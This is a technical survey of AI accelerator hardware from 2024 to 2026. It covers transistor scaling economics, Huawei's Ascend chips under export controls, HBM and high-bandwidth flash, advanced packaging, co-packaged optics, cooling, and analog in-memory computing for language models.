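Smaller transistors used to be cheaper as well. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives these estimates relative to a 12-nanometer process:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A 3-nanometer wafer costs 24% more than a 5-nanometer wafer. TSMC reports 1.3 times the transistor density, so the cost per transistor falls by less than 5%. Buyers of 3-nanometer chips mainly pay for lower power use and for fitting more transistors on each die.

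*Defying Moore* argues that a specialized chip made on a 12-nanometer process can compete with GPUs on newer ones. It first estimates how much faster a chip would become if only its transistors improved. The calculation divides the running time into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays. Going from 12 to 3 nanometers makes the arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. If language models spend 64% of their time on arithmetic, 26% on memory traffic and 10% on delays, which become 2.6 times shorter, the speed-up is

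1/(0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the overall speedup only from 2.9 to 3.4 times. The speedup depends heavily on the mix of prefill and decode, since prefill would gain far more than 2.9 times while decode for a single user would gain almost nothing.

The second part of the argument is the Galileo design, a grid of simple cores with wide arithmetic units. It leaves out the large register files that a GPU needs for its thousands of threads, and each core sends data to other cores before the receiving core requests it. In simulation, a 12-nanometer version with about the same peak speed as the A100 was 2.5 times as fast on inference and 2.2 times as fast on training, averaged over a standard set of models. It was also six to seven times as efficient. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 on inference and 1.1 times as fast on training.

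Nobody has built Galileo, and these results look optimistic. The comparison uses the slower, 350-watt version of the H100. The 700-watt version has 31% more peak speed, which could erase the lead in training. The larger Galileo also has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, so Llama 3 70B in 16-bit form would need five of them instead of two H100s. A sixfold advantage is also surprising because Dally estimates that specialized circuits are about twice as efficient as a GPU's matrix instructions. A company with access to 3-nanometer manufacturing could also use it to build Galileo, so better design can compensate for older transistors only until competitors with newer ones adopt it.

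### What Huawei's chips show

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, provides a test on real hardware of what the newest transistors offer, because US export controls keep it from using TSMC's newest processes. The controls also keep its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, from buying lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC instead exposes each fine layer several times with longer-wavelength light, which takes longer and produces more defects.

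Huawei's main chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC's 7-nanometer process, so it is a better test of older transistors than of Chinese manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI puts each of its two dies at about 665 square millimeters, while the H100 has a single die of 814 square millimeters. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 0.76 times the H100's, so it does a little under half as much arithmetic per square millimeter. The H100's 5-nanometer transistors are about 1.8 times as dense, by the estimates in *Defying Moore*, and that difference alone would reduce the 910C's arithmetic per square millimeter to 0.55 times the H100's. By this rough measure, Huawei's design uses its transistors about as well as Nvidia's. Huawei made up much of the difference by using more silicon. The gap is wider in use, with DeepSeek's tests putting the 910C at 60% of the H100's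 inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*.

Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them with optical links and does more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack. But Tom's Hardware reports that it draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack, and uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. SemiAnalysis considers this a sensible trade-off in China, where electricity is plentiful.

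A data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the result on a larger scale. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and assumed Huawei had filled each building with chips sold four months earlier. From this, they calculated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

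Older transistors explain only part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the operating computers, and Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centers lists about 946 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 therefore has 5.6 times as much power, and it does about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. That difference in computing per megawatt is close to the difference between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack. The difference in total power reflects the size of the Horinger site, which depends on how many chips Huawei can get as well as how good they are.

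Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimeters to lower the share of defective dies, because the probability that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. If 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density, and 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies.

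Huawei's Ascend 950 peaks at 2 petaFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 has twice the silicon area and somewhat denser transistors. The remaining factor of about three comes from differences in matrix units, clock speed and power. The decode version of the 950 has half the B300's memory bandwidth, so the gap should be smaller when generating text. But it needs HBM, which export controls also restrict. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production and estimates that Huawei will supply less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

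The gap in transistor density will probably persist. SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the N3P process used for Rubin, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per square millimeter of footprint and uses 41% less power. But an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and Huawei does not expect to use the method in an Ascend until 2030.

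## 2024 to 2026: memory stacks, packaging, optical links and cooling

Much of Rubin's gain in transistors over the H100 came from putting two large dies into one package. Manufacturers rely more on joining dies as transistor shrinking slows. They then have to supply those dies with data, connect the packages to each other and remove more heat from a small area.

### How manufacturers assemble an AI chip

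Most chips sit on an organic substrate, a small multilayer circuit board. Its wires are too coarse for the thousands of connections between a GPU and its HBM. Manufacturers therefore place the GPU dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, and attach the interposer to the substrate. The interposer can be a single piece of silicon, but large ones are expensive. Other interposers are mostly organic, with small silicon bridges where two dies meet. Intel's EMIB embeds the bridges in the substrate and needs no interposer.

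Besides its two large dies and eight HBM stacks, a Rubin package has separate small dies for outside links, according to SemiAnalysis.

Each HBM stack needs a wide, short connection to the GPU die's edge, which designers call the shoreline. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, point out that a larger interposer has room for more stacks but does not lengthen the shoreline. The reticle limit stops the die from growing, and a second die uses some of its own edge to connect to the first. Manufacturers have therefore raised total bandwidth mainly by making each stack faster.

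### Six generations of HBM

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies on top of a base die, which communicates with the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the stack. Its bandwidth in bytes per second is the number of data pins times the bits per second on each pin, divided by 8. Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson of Google list these maximum values in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*:

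| | HBM | HBM2 | HBM2E | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Data pins | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gigabits per second per pin | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Stack bandwidth (GB/s) | 128 | 307 | 461 | 819 | 1,254 | 2,048 |
| Stack capacity (GiB) | 4 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 64 |

HBM4 gets its higher bandwidth from having twice as many pins as its predecessor. The standard, announced on Business Wire in April 2025, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second per pin, but Nvidia wanted more for its Rubin GPU. Rubin's original bandwidth figure of 22 terabytes per second would have required 10.7 gigabits per second per pin, and the current figure of 19.2 terabytes per second requires 9.4.

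Faster and taller stacks cost more. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025. Ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its 2022 price per gigabyte by 2025. Ma and Patterson attribute HBM's rise to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks. If each die had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, for example, 89% of 12-die stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-die stacks. The capacity of DRAM dies is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, which began in 2014, will take more than ten years.

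Prices for every kind of memory and storage rose sharply in 2026 because demand exceeded supply. HBM makes a shortage worse because, by Micron's estimate, it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was planning stacks of eight dies instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. With the same dies, this would reduce capacity by a third. Bandwidth need not fall, because an HBM4 stack reaches its full rated bandwidth with only four dies, according to Yoon and colleagues. A single user's decode speed would therefore stay the same, but the GPU would have less room for KV caches.

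### High-bandwidth flash

SanDisk's stacked flash, called high-bandwidth flash, would provide much more capacity than HBM, and SK hynix has since joined its development. A rough comparison by Ma and Patterson shows the advantages and drawbacks:

| | Flash stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrive | microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
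| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Write endurance | low | high |

Flash is slow to respond, so a stack can reach this bandwidth only by reading from many places at once. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) simulates a stack of 16 dies, each with 32 sections called planes. If all 512 planes each read a 4-kilobyte page at the same time, the stack delivers 2 megabytes every 2 microseconds, or 1 terabyte per second.

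Much of that bandwidth is useless if the GPU does not need those 2 megabytes at that moment. In an earlier design, H3, the compiler requests weights one layer in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the compiler cannot predict which experts the router will choose. In the simulation, 86% to 96% of the data H3 read from flash for such models was wasted, because it arrived too late or a small buffer discarded it too soon. FLINT's controller instead groups the GPU's actual requests by page and keeps the data in the flash's own buffers until the GPU has used it.

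With FLINT, each GPU generated 2.2 times as many tokens on average as in a system with only HBM. The HBM-only system needed four to eight GPUs just to hold each model, and with a single user those GPUs spent 74% to 85% of the time waiting for one another. With 64 users the waiting time fell to as little as 22%, so flash had a smaller advantage. Flash saved energy only on mixture-of-experts models. Llama 3.1 405B, which reads all its weights for every token, used 1.64 times as much energy with flash.

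Ma and Patterson consider flash suitable for storing weights because it wears out mainly through rewriting, and weights do not change during inference. But reading also forces rewriting, because each read slightly disturbs the other cells in the same block. Oliveira and colleagues assume that the controller has to copy a block to a fresh place after a million reads. If generating each token requires reading all 1,024 pages in a block, the block reaches that limit after about 980 tokens, or 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The team's simulations give about 25 seconds. With a rewrite every 25 seconds, flash that can survive 100,000 rewrites would last 29 days.

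Flash that survived 10 million rewrites would last eight years on average, but no vendor had published an endurance figure for these stacks. Copying blocks in place would also slow decode about twentyfold, so FLINT gives each die a spare plane for rewriting blocks while the other planes serve reads.

Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, also put KV caches in flash, which Ma and Patterson had considered infeasible because caches change so often. The following simulated results are for GPUs with eight flash stacks in addition to their eight HBM stacks, which hold the weights:

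| Model and workload | Completion time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights | −21% | +16% |
| GLM-5.2, a mixture of experts | −52% | −23% |
| GLM-5.2, conversations five times as long | −85% | −62% |

The extra capacity lets a GPU serve more users in one batch, so it reads the weights less often per token. GLM-5.2's attention also reads only selected parts of the cache, whereas Qwen reads all of it each time, which uses more energy because the cache is in flash. But adding eight stacks makes the package larger. When four flash stacks instead replaced four HBM stacks, Qwen took 6% longer than with HBM alone.

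Across the GLM-5.2 systems with flash, each token took 65% longer on average. Flash is therefore better suited to agents that work in the background than to customers who pay for fast answers.

To reduce wear, Yu and colleagues first start requests whose caches are already on the GPU, and they keep 10% of the memory free when admitting new requests. In the Qwen test, this extended the flash's estimated life from 0.99 to 13.63 years. The estimate assumes even wear and leaves out the rewriting that reads cause, so the flash's actual life would probably be shorter.

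### Computing near memory or inside it

Designers can also raise bandwidth by moving arithmetic closer to the DRAM. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory, which puts digital processors on the same die as the memory cells, from processing-near-memory, which puts them on a separate die nearby. Processing-in-memory provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing-near-memory.

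They still prefer processing-near-memory to processing-in-memory for data centers. Processing-in-memory puts processors on the DRAM chip, where they take space from the memory, and DRAM manufacturing processes produce slow, inefficient logic. Software would also have to divide a model into pieces that each fit in one memory bank, typically 32 to 64 megabytes. DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit form would need more than 10,000 such pieces. Near-memory processors can use pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes, so the same model would need only a few dozen.

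HBM's base die is a natural place for such processors. Marvell has designed a custom base die, made with an advanced logic process, that also takes over the memory controller. It carries 4.1 terabytes per second over 1,024 connections. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, report Marvell's claim that the design frees about 60% of the GPU area used for HBM. They estimate that Rubin uses 16% of its die area for HBM, so a similar change would free about a tenth of the die. Nvidia has announced custom HBM for Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

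Yoon and colleagues, most of them at the HBM manufacturer SK hynix, would remove the central GPU. Their design, CASCADE, is a 4 × 4 grid of HBM stacks with processors in every base die. Its bandwidth is 44 terabytes per second, more than twice Rubin's, mainly because it has twice as many stacks and they don't have to share the edge of a GPU. Each processor works mostly on data in its own stack. Cutting the bandwidth of the links between stacks from 1,024 to 128 gigabytes per second slowed decode by only 2.4% to 4.2% in one test, so an ordinary organic substrate could be enough to connect them. Their model predicts up to 4.65 times the decode throughput of other advanced designs. CASCADE handles only decode, so operators would still need other chips for prefill.

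### Hybrid bonding and heat in stacked dies

Stacking memory directly on a processor allows connections across the whole surface of the die instead of only along its edge. But heat from the lower die has to pass through the dies above it. DRAM cells lose charge faster when they are hot, and above 85 °C the memory normally has to refresh them twice as often. Ma and Patterson suggest limiting the heat by running the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, which is acceptable for decode because decode needs little arithmetic.

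Better joints between the dies also help. Manufacturers usually join HBM dies with solder bumps and fill the gaps with a material that conducts heat poorly. In hybrid bonding, they instead polish the two facing surfaces, each made of copper pads set in insulator, until both are almost perfectly flat. The insulators stick together on contact, and heating then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.

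Samsung found that this reduced a memory stack's thermal resistance, its temperature rise per watt, by about 19%. In a liquid-cooled package similar to Blackwell, the total thermal resistance for HBM fell by only 7.7%, because the heat still had to pass through the rest of the cooling system. Samsung estimates that the package could use about 4% more power at the same temperature.

Hybrid bonding also allows far more connections per unit area than solder bumps. Ahmad and colleagues report that Applied Materials and EV Group bonded wafers with contacts 450 nanometers apart and achieved a 98% yield on chains of 20 million links. That spacing gives almost 5 million contacts per square millimeter, compared with about 770 for solder bumps 36 micrometers apart.

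High yields depend on clean surfaces and careful heating. Intel tried temperatures of 175 °C and 200 °C to reduce stress, and in two of three samples only about 60% of the connections worked. Intel considers that figure a lower bound because the test structures had problems.

### Rubin Ultra's retreat to two dies

Large packages tend to warp because silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree and an organic substrate by about 15. When a package cools from the soldering temperature of 260 °C to room temperature, a 70-millimeter strip of substrate shrinks about 0.2 millimeters more than the same length of silicon. This difference, which is wider than the spacing of many solder bumps, bends the package and may cause some joints to fail.

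Nvidia originally planned Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, as a package with four reticle-sized dies and 16 HBM stacks holding 1 terabyte in total, according to Wccftech. In April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that the plan had shifted to two dies. The four-die package would have measured 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, which would have seriously affected yield and cost. In June, Shilov's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) cited a report that attributed the change to "manufacturing execution concerns".

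These accounts come from analysts and the trade press, not from Nvidia, but they all describe manufacturing as the main obstacle. TSMC had announced even larger interposers for 2027, so the problem was probably yield and cost rather than a fixed maximum size. The high price of HBM would also have made a 1-terabyte package less attractive. Nvidia can still put two smaller packages on one circuit board, but data then have to travel farther between them.

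Intel hopes to make larger packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. It has shown a test package 240 millimeters on each side, with an area of about 67 reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in the sample at Intel's booth.

### From copper to light

Copper links between packages have become shorter as data rates have risen. At higher frequencies, current flows in a thinner outer layer of the wire, which raises resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. Ethernet standards allow passive copper cables of up to 5 meters at 25 gigabits per second per lane, 3 meters at 50, 2 meters at 100 and 1 meter at 200. The copper cables in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack are already close to the length limit.

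Connecting more GPUs within a rack has also proved difficult. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack is reportedly late because of problems with its midplane, a large circuit board that replaces cables (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

Light can travel much farther through glass fiber than electrical signals can through copper. In an optical link, a laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator blocks or passes it to make pulses. A detector at the other end converts the pulses back into electrical signals. Data centers normally do these conversions in pluggable modules at the edge of a switch. The electrical signal first has to cross the switch's circuit board, and the module then cleans it up with a signal processor that uses a lot of power. Google's optical switches redirect the light between racks, but the chips at both ends still need their signals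 converted to and from light.

Co-packaged optics puts the modulators and detectors in the same package as the switch or GPU. Nvidia says a port of 1.6 terabits per second uses 9 watts with this design, compared with 30 watts with a pluggable module, or 5.6 picojoules per bit instead of 19. A Rubin GPU sends 14.4 terabits per second over NVLink, so optical links would use about 80 watts per GPU with co-packaged optics and 270 watts with pluggable modules, not counting the switches.

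Co-packaged optics are harder to repair than pluggable modules. Technicians can replace a broken module in minutes, but a fault in co-packaged optics may require a new switch or GPU. Lasers fail most often, so manufacturers usually keep them in separate, replaceable units. In October 2025 Broadcom announced that its co-packaged optics had run for a million port-hours at Meta without a link interruption. A system with 10,000 ports would reach that total in about four days, so the test doesn't show how often a large GPU system would lose a link.

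Heat from the GPU also affects the optics. In Marvell's comparison, the optical chip warmed by less than 5 °C on the substrate but by about 25 °C on a silicon interposer, which conducts more of the GPU's heat. Marvell's modulators tolerate temperature changes better than the more common ring-shaped ones, but Ahmad and colleagues expect Marvell's type to be hard to mass-produce. Marvell's test chip sent 224 gigabits per second in each direction, about one sixty-fourth of what Rubin's NVLink needs.

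Broadcom and Nvidia sell network switches with co-packaged optics, but links between GPUs in a scale-up domain still use copper. In March 2026 Nvidia announced two domains with optical links, one of 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs and one of 1,152 Feynman GPUs (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *Nvidia*, 2026). By July, James was reporting that the Rubin Ultra version would probably arrive late or in small numbers, and that a production-ready optical NVLink switch was unlikely before the Feynman generation.

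### Cooling, heat-spreading materials and glass

A Rubin GPU produces 2,300 watts of heat. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, removing that heat takes about 3.3 liters of water per minute, or more than 11,000 liters of air. NVIDIA designed its Rubin racks to use water at 45 °C, which outdoor air can cool in most climates without refrigeration.

The water normally flows through a metal cold plate pressed against the package. Between the plate and the silicon are one or two layers of thermal paste or a similar material, and often a metal lid. TSMC tested cooling with and without these layers, using heaters with roughly the area of Rubin's main dies and water at 40 °C. The package could shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts with a lid at 1 to 2 liters per minute, and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without one. Raising the flow above 4 liters per minute helped little because the paste limited the flow of heat. TSMC then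 formed tiny pillars on the back of the silicon and let water flow between them, which raised the figure to 5.3 kilowatts at 8 liters per minute.

Microsoft cut coolant channels into the silicon of a working Nvidia GH200. With coolant flowing at 1 liter per minute, thermal resistance fell by 51–60% for the GPU but only 27–37% for the HBM, which still had a cold plate. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations and found no erosion of the channels. A week of continuous operation also went well, but Microsoft is still testing how often such systems fail in a cluster.

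Operators who keep cold plates can use better thermal interface materials. The packaging company SPIL measured a thermal conductivity of 10 watts per meter-kelvin for a mixture of liquid metal and carbon fiber, compared with 4 for a commercial silicone paste. After 1,000 hours at 150 °C, the carbon-fiber mixture still covered 95% of the surface, compared with 75% for a silicone-based liquid-metal mixture.

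To help cool 3D chip stacks, researchers at Purdue, Aveiro and UCLA surrounded the solder bumps with diamond. The resulting layer spread heat sideways about 20 times as well as ordinary bumps and filler, but the researchers tested it on one side of a single structure, not in a finished stack.

Glass could replace the organic core of the substrate, since it is stiffer and manufacturers can match its expansion more closely to silicon's. The packaging companies Amkor and STATS ChipPAC measured 30% to 40% less warping in glass-core substrates than in organic ones. But cutting glass leaves small flaws at the edges that can grow into cracks. STATS ChipPAC's 74-millimeter glass packages failed every stage of testing until it coated their edges, after which they passed. Intel has made a 510 × 515 millimeter glass panel with 24 layers, and the units cut from it survived thermal-shock tests without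 such cracks. Ahmad and colleagues still conclude that glass is not yet ready for high-volume production.

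## 2024 to 2026: analog, optical and other new devices applied to language models

When a GPU generates text for a single user, its multipliers are idle most of the time while weights are read from memory. A crossbar multiplies inside the memory that holds the weights, so it should suit this task well. But even the larger of the two crossbar chips that IBM published in 2023 held at most 17.8 million weights, about 1/450 as many as Llama 3 8B has. Language models also posed two difficulties that image classifiers did not. First, attention multiplies by keys and values that change with every token, and a crossbar takes a long time to rewrite. Second, digital chips had begun to use 4-bit weights, so a model's tolerance of low precision no longer gave analog chips an advantage.

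### Flash memory that multiplies

In November 2026 IBM and the memory maker Micron described a chip that stores weights much more densely (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM*). The chip joins a 14-nanometer logic die to a wafer of 3D NAND by hybrid bonding. 3D NAND is flash memory with its cells in dozens of layers. Copper contacts carry the inputs from the logic die to the memory and bring the column currents back to 2,048 analog-to-digital converters.

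The chip multiplies with one tier at a time. Each of its four arrays stores a 512 × 256 matrix in every tier, so the 48 tiers that the team measured hold

4 × 48 × 512 × 256 ≈ 25 million weights

The paper gives this as 24M, and the density as 4.8M weights per square millimeter, where M means 1,048,576. In ordinary millions, the density is 5.0 million per square millimeter. Each weight takes four flash cells because both inputs and weights can be negative. Two of the cells are set to one of 16 conductance levels, and the other two conduct as little as possible.

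An 8-bit input arrives in slices, starting with the most significant bit. The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) counts how often the column's current fills a small capacitor. Charge left over at the end of a slice would normally be lost, but keeping it for the next slice clearly reduced the error. At the fastest setting reported, a multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds and is about as accurate as exact arithmetic with 3-bit weights. Slower settings come closer to the accuracy of exact arithmetic with 4-bit weights.

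The team loaded an image classifier with 11 million weights onto the chip, which did the multiplications in all the weight layers while software did the rest. The classifier recognized 95.96% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, its accuracy was 76.57%, compared with 79.8% in software.

Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with five others. The efficiency figures are for 8-bit inputs.

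| Chip | Weights per mm² | Time per multiplication | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash (2026) | 5.0 million | 360 ns | 4.2 |
| Flash, from the company Mythic (2022) | 420,000 | 9,600 ns | 5.2 |
| Phase-change, IBM's speech chip (2023) | 68,000 | 256 ns | 20 |
| Phase-change, IBM's 64-core chip (2023) | 29,000 | 133 ns | 9.8 |
| Resistive memory (2025) | 4,000 | 576 ns | 20.7 |
| SRAM with 8-bit weights (2026) | 140,000 | 1.3 ns | 62.8 |

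The new chip is 12 times as dense as the next densest, but it has the lowest energy efficiency of the six. The efficiency figures are also incomplete. The SRAM figure does not include reloading weights, and the speech chip as a whole reached at most 12.4 TOPS/W. The team measured the 3D NAND chip's power while it repeated a few multiplications in a loop, so that figure does not cover a complete network.

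The density figure is based on 5 square millimeters of logic circuits, of which the flash takes up only about 0.25 square millimeters. Smaller logic would raise the density, and the team plans to shrink it by removing test features and replacing a large SRAM buffer. For now, digital memory is at least as dense. TSMC's 2-nanometer SRAM could store about 8 million 4.5-bit weights per square millimeter, not counting the area needed for multipliers. Taalas fits 8 billion weights on a single die by building them into the circuits.

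### The comparison with a GPU

Nvidia lists Rubin at up to 50 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and a maximum power of 2,300 watts, or about 22 TOPS/W. That is five times the flash chip's figure, and the wattage includes HBM and links. But a GPU gets near its peak only when it uses each weight many times.

For a single user, the energy used to read weights matters more. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for DRAM, fetching a 4.5-bit weight takes about 22 picojoules. The flash chip uses about 0.5 picojoules to multiply by a weight it already holds. A GPU that serves several users at once can share each fetch among them, and its arithmetic adds about 0.1 picojoules per weight for each user. By this rough calculation, the GPU uses less energy than the flash chip once it serves more than about 60 users.

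The flash chip would therefore suit the same market as Nvidia's LPX, which provides fast answers for relatively few users. Narayanan and colleagues suggest a similar split, with the fully connected layers held in analog memory and DRAM left free for KV caches.

### Making language models tolerate analog errors

Mythic's chip, the largest in the table, holds only about 80 million weights. IBM has run ALBERT, a compact transformer with roughly 12 million weights, on phase-change hardware. For larger language models, researchers simulate how analog errors would affect the answers.

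Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) extended hardware-aware training to existing language models in *Analog Foundation Models*. This method adds noise to the weights while a network learns. Two small models trained this way performed about as well under analog noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. The training also made the models easier to convert to low-precision formats for digital chips. However, it took billions of tokens, and an operator would have to repeat it for every new model.

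Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, avoid training by changing how a layer's numbers appear on the array. For a layer with weights W and input x, they use the identity

Wx = Rᵀ[(RW)(x − μ)] + Wμ

Here μ is the average input and R is a fixed rotation. The array stores RW and multiplies it by x − μ. Digital circuits then undo the rotation and add Wμ, which is known in advance and so never passes through the noisy array.

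The rotation helps because all the columns of an array typically share one ADC range. If one output is 8 and three others are 0, the range has to reach 8. After the rotation, all four have a magnitude of 4, so the ADC can use steps half as large. When the digital circuits reverse an ordinary rotation of this kind, an error of 1 in all four columns can become an error of 2 in a single output. Karfakis and Gupta use a version that keeps the error at 1 in each output. They also mix inputs only within an array, since mixing them across arrays can increase the total ADC error.

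Microsoft's language model Phi-4 averaged 74.4% on four tests in ordinary floating point. On simulated resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming, it averaged 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it. The method's extra digital work was less than 1% of all operations. Smaller models lost more accuracy. In a direct comparison, the retraining approach of Büchel and colleagues did slightly better, scoring 79.7% against 78.4% for Phi-3-mini and 45.5% against 42.8% for Llama 3.2 1B.

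In mixture-of-experts models, a few experts can stay digital while the rest run on analog hardware. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a digital chip for attention and the other parts that process every token, which typically contain only 5% to 6% of the weights. It also keeps the experts with the largest weight vectors digital. It proves, for a simplified model, that experts for common tokens develop larger weights, which are more affected by errors in programming the analog devices.

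Analog circuits can also reach high precision by repeating a calculation on the remaining error. Zhong Sun of Peking University, a co-author of the review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), led a 2025 project that solved systems of equations this way with 3-bit resistive memory. Suppose a circuit should solve 4x = 10 but behaves as if the 4 were a 5. It returns x = 2, which leaves an error of 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. Solving again for that error adds 0.4, and the next round adds 0.08, bringing x closer to 2.5. The multiplication used to find the error has to be accurate, so the team split it among several low-precision arrays.

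The chips solved 16 × 16 systems of equations to 24-bit precision. The team projected 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors, but did not measure this on a large problem. Generating text with a language model rarely requires solving equations, so the solver is more relevant to wireless signal processing and perhaps to some training methods.

### Attention inside analog memory

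A model's weights can be programmed into a chip once and used for years. But attention also needs new keys and values for every token, as *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out. Each token adds 65,536 numbers to the KV cache of Llama 3 8B. At Wan and colleagues' 56 microseconds per resistive device, writing them one at a time would take 3.7 seconds. Flash would also wear out from such frequent writing. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which memories that write quickly tend to be large or to lose their contents, while dense, permanent ones write slowly.

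Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, propose using gain cells, which store a number as charge on a capacitor. A separate transistor senses the charge without draining it, as reading would in DRAM. For each new token, the design works as follows:

1. The chip writes the token's key and value into two arrays as 3-bit numbers, using 10-nanosecond pulses.
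2. The query enters the first array as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. The total charge in each column is the score for one earlier token.
3. A small circuit turns each positive score into a new pulse, which is longer for higher scores. Negative scores produce no pulse.
4. These pulses enter the second array, which multiplies them by the stored values. Counters convert the results into digital numbers.

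The signal stays analog between the two arrays, which avoids a set of ADCs. But the circuit in the third step replaces the softmax, which would need the total of all scores, so the model has to be adapted. The design also keeps only the last 1,024 tokens in each layer. An adapted GPT-2 averaged 41.8% on six tests, compared with 43.0% for the public version. An adapted GPT-2 XL averaged 51.7%, below the public version's 55.1% but above the 50.2% of an ordinary version that the team trained under similar conditions.

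Leroux and colleagues estimate that attention on their analog design takes 65 nanoseconds per token and 6.1 nanojoules per head, with most of the energy going to digital control. For attention alone, they report that the design is 100 times as fast as an H100 and uses 70,000 times less energy. The analog figures come from circuit simulations and the GPU figures from measurements. The 2024 preprint subtracts idle power from the GPU measurements.

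The energy ratio exaggerates the benefit of avoiding memory traffic. By that ratio, the H100 used about 5 millijoules for 12 heads, but reading their keys and values from DRAM as 16-bit numbers would take only about 0.13 millijoules. The GPU therefore used most of its energy on other things, probably because one user's short context is too small a task for it to run efficiently. The analog design would still use about 1,700 times less energy than the DRAM traffic alone.

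Area is a greater problem. One attention head with 1,024 tokens takes 0.5 square millimeters, including its control circuits. At that density, a 128K-token cache for Llama 3 8B would fill about 41 dies at the reticle limit. Leroux and colleagues expect that oxide transistors and stacking could make the arrays much smaller.

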